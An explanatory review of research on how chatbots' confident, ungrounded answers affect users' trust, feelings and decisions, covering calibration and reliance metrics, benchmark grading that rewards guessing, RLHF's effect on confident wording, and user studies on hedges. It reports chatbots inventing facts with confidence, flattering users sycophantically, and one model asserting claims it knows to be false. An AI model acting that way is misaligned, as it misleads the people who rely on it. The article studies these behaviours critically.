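# How confident, ungrounded chatbot answers affect trust, feelings and decisions

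## What is harmed, and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. They answer questions about tax, back pain and marriage in the same fluent prose. People have adopted them quickly. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) puts ChatGPT alone at roughly 700 million weekly users by mid-2025.

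An *ungrounded answer* is one that a chatbot states as fact without supporting evidence, either in the model or in a source. Supporting evidence could be a web page the chatbot has just retrieved, or facts repeated many times in its training text. An ungrounded answer may still be correct, for example when a chatbot guesses a date and happens to be right. A chatbot that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake, on the other hand, gives a grounded answer that is wrong. Most experiments can only score answers as right or wrong, so much of the evidence about ungrounded answers is actually about wrong ones.

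Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that her ward manager has promoted a newer colleague and that she is sleeping badly, and asks whether she should resign. The chatbot answers that the manager has shown a pattern of disrespect, that nearby hospitals are competing for staff with her experience, and that it is time to go. It has not searched for any information, and it knows about the manager only from her account.

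The remark about hospitals is a factual claim, and it can distort whom she believes. She may believe it over a friend in recruitment who knows the local market, or she may find out that it was false and start to doubt job listings and advisers that deserved her confidence. The remark about disrespect affects her feelings. She was already annoyed, and now she is sure she was disrespected, though she has learned nothing about why the manager chose as he did. Before she asked for advice, she knew that she had not worked out whether she wanted more money, a different boss or a fortnight's rest. The advice gives her a plan, but she may now be less able to say which of her own reasons it serves.

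The claim about hospitals puts *epistemic trust* at risk, which is the readiness to take what someone tells you as true, relevant to you and usable elsewhere. Her new certainty about the manager involves *emotional calibration*, the fit between how strongly you feel (sure of being right, reassured, alarmed, attached) and what the facts warrant. The plan affects her *decision clarity*, which means knowing what you know and don't know, what you value, and which reasons drive your choice.

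Each of these can be harmed without the others. The hospitals may really be hiring, but that would not improve her judgement of the manager. A calm, balanced reply could still make the decision for her. The conversation might have helped her if the chatbot had asked what she would miss about the ward.

The remark about disrespect is also an example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts support. Sycophantic answers are often ungrounded, but many ungrounded answers, such as an invented court case, don't flatter the user.

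### Believing what others say

The psychological account of epistemic trust grew out of work on infants and psychotherapy. Fonagy, Luyten and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Trust, Psychopathology and the Great Psychotherapy Debate*, describe it as trust in the authenticity and personal relevance of knowledge that other people pass on. In their account, children must take somebody's word for much of what they learn, because they can't tell what a tool or a custom is for by looking at it. A caregiver who takes an interest in the child's own mind gives the child a reason to do so, and the child becomes less wary and absorbs the lesson as personally relevant. Fonagy and colleagues think therapy works in much the same way. When a therapist's account of the patient's state strikes the patient as accurate, the patient becomes less wary and can resume learning from other people.

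A chatbot's fluent restatement of a user's troubles resembles this recognition. But the theory is about parents and therapists, who know the person in front of them, so we cannot tell from it whether a machine's paraphrase has the same effect.

In *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire and tested it on two British samples of 500 and 705 people. Respondents rate statements from 1 to 7. People who score high on trust find it easier to take in information from someone who knows them well. Those who score high on mistrust expect to get hurt if they trust what people say, and those who score high on credulity are easily persuaded, even against what they previously believed. The answers formed three related but distinct factors, so the same person can score high on both mistrust and credulity. Mistrust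 and credulity were associated with childhood adversity and more symptoms of mental illness. Trust was not associated with fewer symptoms, although the team had predicted it would be.

So the direction of a change in trust doesn't by itself show whether the change is a harm or a gain. The questionnaire's statements are about people, and it is designed to measure a fairly stable disposition, so it may not reliably detect the effects of a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot. Psychologists are also still testing the questionnaire itself, for instance in *Replicability or revision?*, a 2026 study of the German version.

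The counterpart of epistemic trust is *epistemic vigilance*. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that these mechanisms keep the risks of trusting others tolerable. Vigilance in their sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still monitor each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone lurches.

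People can direct this attention at the source or at the content. A reliable source has to be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. The nurse can judge her friend in recruitment on both counts, but she has much less evidence for judging a chatbot. Its competence varies from question to question with few outward signs, and benevolence hardly applies to a program. It has no motive to deceive her, but Sperber and colleagues count indifference to the truth, as well as malice, as a failing in an informant. She is left to check the content, which requires the knowledge she was asking for.

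Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that the mind accepts what it hears first and examines it afterwards. They told participants they would be learning Hopi words, showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal marking it true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When another team used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. If that is right, a nurse asking about her livelihood may be harder to mislead than a volunteer answering trivia, and applying results from quiz questions to personal decisions requires further evidence.

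### Stand-ins for feelings and decisions

"Emotional calibration" and "decision clarity" are not standard research measures. Related studies use narrower measures, each of which can mislead.

To measure effects on feelings, researchers can ask people before and after a conversation how certain they are that they are in the right, or how willing they are to repair a conflict, for example by apologising. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a rise in certainty is an error only if the facts don't support it. Similarly, a person who loses interest in making peace with a violent partner has probably come to see the situation better. Researchers therefore also need an outside judgement of who was at fault, which is seldom available for the quarrels people bring to chatbots.

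A common measure of effects on decisions is how often people answer "I don't know" when the experiment allows it. This captures *suspending judgment*, or declining to answer or decide because one does not know enough. A lower rate is not a harm if the additional answers are correct, so the rate can be interpreted only alongside accuracy. A related measure compares people's confidence with their accuracy. Later regret is closest to what the nurse would care about, but measuring it requires a follow-up months afterwards, and it mixes judgment with luck. She might regret a well-considered resignation because her new employer closed the ward. None of these methods tests whether she knows her own reasons, which is the hardest part of decision clarity to measure.

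### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. The definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on or adopting a chatbot's answer, whether or not you say you trust it.

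A person can follow advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that also found a gap between use and trust: two thirds reported using AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Convenience probably explains a good deal of that use. Researchers who ask only about trust may therefore miss most of what people do, and those who record only clicks or copied answers cannot tell whether people believed the answers or were just in a hurry.

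People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. Jaidka and Cai, who see this as a design problem first and a user problem second, borrow terms for the two errors from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's research on automation. *Misuse* is relying on a system for things it cannot handle, and *disuse* is abandoning a system that would have helped. For single answers, the corresponding terms are *overreliance*, which is adopting a wrong answer, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* means adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

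Researchers have studied overreliance more than under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, and found that 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had little expertise and little at stake.

### Measuring confidence

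Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, collected two numbers for each answer a model gave. One was the probability that the model's internal scores assigned to the answer. The other was the probability that a human reader gave it after seeing the model's explanation. Either set of numbers can then be compared with how often the answers were right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. Sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence, with nₘ answers in bin m, and compute:

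ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in bin m − share correct in bin m|

Suppose a user is 90% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50, and 60% of each batch are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. Because the formula uses absolute differences, the result doesn't show whether the user is overconfident or underconfident.

The *calibration gap* is the difference between how likely users think an answer is to be right and how likely the model's own probabilities make it. For one answer:

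gap = human confidence − model confidence

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the gap between a model's confidence and a reader's with a question on which the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46 and a reader, persuaded by the explanation, gives it 0.95. The gap is 0.49, and the answer is wrong. They also compare human and model calibration errors over a set of questions, and in their experiments the human error was larger. A small gap does not prove good judgement, since the model's probabilities may also be inaccurate. Two of the three models in the study were overconfident, so a user whose confidence matched theirs perfectly would have been overconfident too.

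Users also need to tell right answers from wrong ones, and calibration doesn't measure how well they do this. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a user is 70% confident in every answer, her calibration error is zero, but she has no idea which answers to reject. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called *discrimination*. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation of middling discrimination, with a well-calibrated confidence signal and an AUC of 0.71. Cutting the model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

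### Measuring reliance

When advice is a number, researchers use the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person travels:

weight on advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If the nurse thinks a fair settlement would be four months' pay, the chatbot suggests ten and she then asks for seven, the weight is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give the highest scores to the people who changed their answers least.) The weight measures only how much the advice influenced her, not whether it should have.

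For questions with a right answer, Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of rates that do take this into account. Participants answer a question, see the advice and answer again. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right

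*Relative self-reliance* covers the reverse:

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, includes those cases, so it counts mistakes the person had already made alone as overreliance.

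Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a text classifier, a much simpler program than a chatbot. They chose the reviews so that half of the program's verdicts were wrong. When the program gave only its verdict, participants switched to correct advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. When it also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the first rate rose to 39%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and the second hardly changed. Average trust ratings were nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

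Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions don't involve the independent first answer that the two-step procedure requires, and that stating one may anchor the second. The nurse asked because she had no first answer. Her question also has no answer key. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for such open-ended output.

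Schoeffer and colleagues measure reliance without asking users for a first answer of their own, and they separate the amount of reliance from its quality. A made-up example shows why that separation matters. A chatbot answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right, and a user accepts most of its answers. The designers then add a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and the user accepts fewer.

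| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 66 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 24 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 66 |
| Right minus wrong acceptances | 42 | 42 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 72 |

With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. The user therefore makes 72 correct decisions both before the warning (66 right answers accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected) and after it (54 accepted and 18 rejected). After the warning, the user relies on the chatbot less but decides no better. Schoeffer and colleagues' score for the quality of reliance also stays the same, at 0.6. It places the user's accuracy on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1) that anyone could achieve while accepting the same number of answers.

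After the warning, the user is somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers the user accepts, fell from 80% to 40%, but acceptance of right answers also fell, from 94% to 77%. The warning would look like a success in a study that reported only the first figure and a failure in one that reported only the second. Someone who accepted 66 answers at random would make about 56 correct decisions, so the warned user is 16 above chance, compared with 6 before. But because most of this chatbot's answers are right, the improvement only just makes up for the extra refusals, and the user avoids 12 errors but loses 12 good answers. That is an even trade if the questions are trivia, and a very good one if a wrong answer means the wrong dose of a drug.

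## Why chatbots give confident answers without evidence

The nurse's chatbot used the same tone to claim that nearby hospitals were competing for staff as it would have used to give the boiling point of water. Companies build chatbots in stages, and something at each stage favours a firm answer over an admission of ignorance, even though nobody deliberately programs them to bluff.

### Rare facts

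The first stage is *pretraining*, in which a program uses a vast collection of text to adjust the model until it predicts the next word well. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model soon learns to spell correctly because spelling follows rules that recur millions of times. No such rule gives a stranger's birthday, so if the date is missing from the text, the model cannot work it out from the rest. It still learns what a birthday looks like and can produce a plausible one.

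Plausible falsehoods from chatbots are usually called *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with questions about its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. They got three different wrong titles, two of them with the wrong university.

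Kalai and colleagues explain these errors by comparing writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random but plausible errors. Let the model sort the pile by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text at that cutoff. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the sorting error. For birthdays that never appeared in the text, sorting is close to random guessing, with an error near 1/2, so nearly every such date the model writes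 will be wrong.

To estimate how often this happens, they use a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be one you haven't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right because that one appears so often. Hospital staffing around one town is much more like the stranger's birthday, and it also changes from month to month.

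The theory is at least as much about grounding as about truth. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source documents might contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 result covers both grounding and truth because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many errors, and models copy some of them.

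Chatbots can give confident wrong answers even when a question doesn't involve rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text. But later training could, in principle, teach a model to abstain when it lacks evidence.

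### Points for guessing

Kalai and colleagues think later training often fails to do this because of how the field grades models. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave credit for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details.

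Under such grading a guess can only help. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 points from answering and 0 from abstaining, and even a one-in-365 stab at a birthday is worth more than a blank. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself and scoring as follows:

- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1−t)

For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

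p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain. (The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
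| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the older model first. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives the older model −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, which is an indication of how hard the questions are.

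The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the grading causes. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They matter to the extent that developers train for high scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue for that link without measuring it. Three of the four work at OpenAI, so it is also somewhat convenient for them to blame the field's tests for what a company's own training produces. Still, companies clearly care about the scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed the best result at any level of effort for each test, and Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described re-running tests under different conditions to raise scores as good for marketing.

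Web search reduces hallucinations because it gives the model something to base an answer on. But when a search turns up nothing useful, ordinary grading still favours guessing over saying "I don't know".

### What raters mark down

Companies also train chatbots on people's opinions of their replies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

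Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When asked plain questions, the models indicated how sure they were in only 5% of answers. When asked to express their confidence, they did so in about 65% of answers, and used emphatic phrases ("I'm certain") more often than phrases that signalled doubt, or *hedges* ("I'm not sure, but"). Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong. The wording did carry some information, since 68% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

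Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of this confident language. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and a version trained on example replies both hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often than it hedged. The team also used a publicly available reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

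The human ratings behind such reward models show a smaller bias against hedging. In the four sets of ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements, which readers tend to take as confident. Some of the raters' bias against hedges may be fair, because hedged answers are more likely to be bad. Answer quality can't explain the reward model's scores, since the openings it scored contained no answers, but scores for such fragments may not carry over to whole replies.

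In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou repeated the test in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin with three models from 2024. They asked each model 7,494 questions in each language, three times each, with worked examples, half of them confident and half doubtful. Of the strongly worded answers, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger of two Llama models and 49% for the smaller. GPT-4o got about 22% of the questions wrong overall, so its strong wording was only a weak guide to accuracy. For the Llama models, the strength of the wording made no significant difference to accuracy.

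The models' tone also followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed doubt, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty. Its accuracy was almost the same in the two languages, at 77% and 76%, which suggests that its tone depends much more on how people write than on what it has evidence for.

Raters may favour agreeable replies as well as confident ones. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo although it had no access to a clock. When the user pointed this out, it agreed completely and apologised. A rater in a hurry might approve of both replies. One conversation is weak evidence, though, and DeVilling bases the claim that ratings systematically reward pleasing answers over accurate ones on argument and other people's studies.

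### Error and abstention in 2026

Those counts of hedges come from models that companies have since replaced. The best independent figures for the models of 2026 count wrong answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set at 0.5. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

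When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The top score was 33 on a leaderboard from earlier in 2026 and 44 on a later one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, still scored 67 on the revised test.

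On each of the three 2026 leaderboards, the results for the model with the most right answers show where the gains came from. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction and division.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
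| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds while abstentions hardly rose, so most of the improvement seems to have come from models answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer. The comparison is rough because it mixes two companies and two versions of the test.

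A model can give more right answers than others without being better at declining when it lacks one. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for right answers but fifteenth for avoiding wrong ones when it lacked the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon lead on the second measure in Artificial Analysis' current figures, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they don't answer correctly. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. Before the leaderboard was revised, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. OpenAI makes the related point that a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

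The laboratories' own reports, called *system cards*, show uneven progress. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But its card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slightly lower net score than Mythos 5 when the models had no access to sources. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

Such tests use hard questions, so their error rates are higher than those ordinary users encounter. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports a test in which an AI grader that could search the web checked replies to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The second figure matters more to someone who acts on a whole reply. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 1.5% and 8.8%, slightly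 worse than those for GPT-5.

Companies choose what to measure in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on hallucination, which covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. Such tests can miss errors that no user noticed, which probably mislead people most. Reuel and Hardy told Fortune that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

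### The polite liar

DeVilling goes further, arguing that the way companies train chatbots makes them structurally indifferent to truth. The argument starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and *bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter speaks for effect without caring what is true. DeVilling uses the term "bullshit" to describe how a system produces assertions, so it doesn't require a chatbot to have intentions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies for seeming helpful, fluent and courteous, and DeVilling argues that none of these qualities measures truth. DeVilling calls the result a "polite liar", though by Frankfurt's definition "polite bullshitter" would be more accurate.

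Raters' approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true, but it carries some information because raters notice some errors and mark them down. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures suggest that models are more likely to abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. The newer model declined about half the questions. If it had picked them at random, it should have lost about half its right answers, but its share of right answers was only 2 percentage points below the older model's, while its share of wrong ones was 49 points lower. Comparing two different models is imperfect, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Kalai and colleagues also cite 2022 research by Saurav Kadavath and others, which found that a model's internal activity and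 its replies to questions about its own answers both help to predict whether those answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues found that models were better calibrated than their readers, which also suggests that a model's uncertainty is related to whether its answers are right.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false" when it judges the harm to be low. If that description is right, it raises another difficulty for the argument, because the behaviour depends on some internal record of what is true and so is closer to what Frankfurt calls lying than to what he calls bullshit.

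DeVilling has a good reply to the evidence on calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70% confident may still phrase every answer as "The answer is X", so its users learn nothing about the 30% risk. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found about hedges. Indifference to truth fairly describes how many replies are worded, but not everything inside the model. The difference matters in practice because developers can train a model to express an estimate it already has.

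All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Judgements without an answer key, such as whether the nurse's manager had shown a pattern of disrespect, are harder to test, and there are signs that the estimates get worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tended to overrate minor variations on existing work.

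## How people read a confident tone, and when they follow wrong answers

Chatbot users normally can't see the probabilities behind a reply, so they judge it largely by its wording. Wording is a fair guide to what a person knows. People who can't explain why a boiler keeps losing pressure usually trail off or admit it, so someone who explains it at length without hesitating has probably repaired a few. Readers judge chatbots the same way, but a chatbot can write a long, fluent explanation as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

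### Longer explanations, surer readers

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well this habit works. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), had 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and rated how likely each answer was to be right. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the answers for themselves.

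In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in one of three tones ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and one of three lengths. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose tone matched its probabilities by keeping, for each question, only the ratings from people who had seen the matching tone. For GPT-3.5, the matching tone was "not sure" for probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

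| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of default text | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched text | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination (AUC), model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers of default text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched text | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

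On the exam questions, readers of the default text had calibration errors about 0.14 to 0.16 larger than the models', mostly because the readers were overconfident. On trivia, the difference was only about 0.02. But readers in all three groups were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities helped show which answers were more likely to be wrong, but the explanations didn't convey this information.

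Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. GPT-3.5's short explanations had a median of 34 words and its long ones 115. Across the three models, readers' confidence rose with each step up in length. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.57 for the briefest version and 0.54 for the long explanations.

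Matching the tone to the probabilities improved both readers' calibration and their discrimination. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 0.20 and their discrimination was 0.65, both better than with the default text. Another 81 people, who read less formulaic versions of the explanations, showed the same pattern.

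However, participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was nearly the same as the model's (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). Expressions of doubt are most useful to people who can look the answer up. Better wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but they had no better answers to give.

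### Plain statements and hedges

Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which an AI agent called Marvin began to answer questions about obscure capital cities. The 25 participants saw only its opening words, such as "I think it's", and could either rely on Marvin or say they would look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after both emphatic openings and plain ones such as "The answer is". After hedges, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The models of that period rarely hedged unless asked, so most of their answers used wording that readers took as confident.

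Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each, this time seeing Marvin's full answers and getting feedback after every decision. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

In the first group, Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time. In the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with great certainty during the first 20 rounds. These participants chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, although by then Marvin's wording always showed which answers were right. In the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers. Those participants chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds, but in 98% of the later ones.

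So early overconfidence, unlike early underconfidence, left participants with a lasting mistaken picture of the system. That mistake may have been too little trust rather than too much. Participants who had met the overconfident Marvin relied on its hedged answers only 9% of the time, too rarely to explain most of their later errors, so they were probably looking up many answers that Marvin had given confidently and correctly. The groups were small. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may do worse. Ordinary users also seldom get immediate feedback.

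People interpret a phrase in light of how the speaker usually talks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three more experiments with this kind of game, each with 50 people. Participants relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. Participants also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. A friendly greeting made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. Participants who came to see the agent as more competent relied on it as much as 30% more, although this is only a correlation.

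How much people rely on a confident or hedged answer also varies by language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who all played in both English and their other language. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. This would make sense if Japanese speakers hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, because a hedge would then be weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure.

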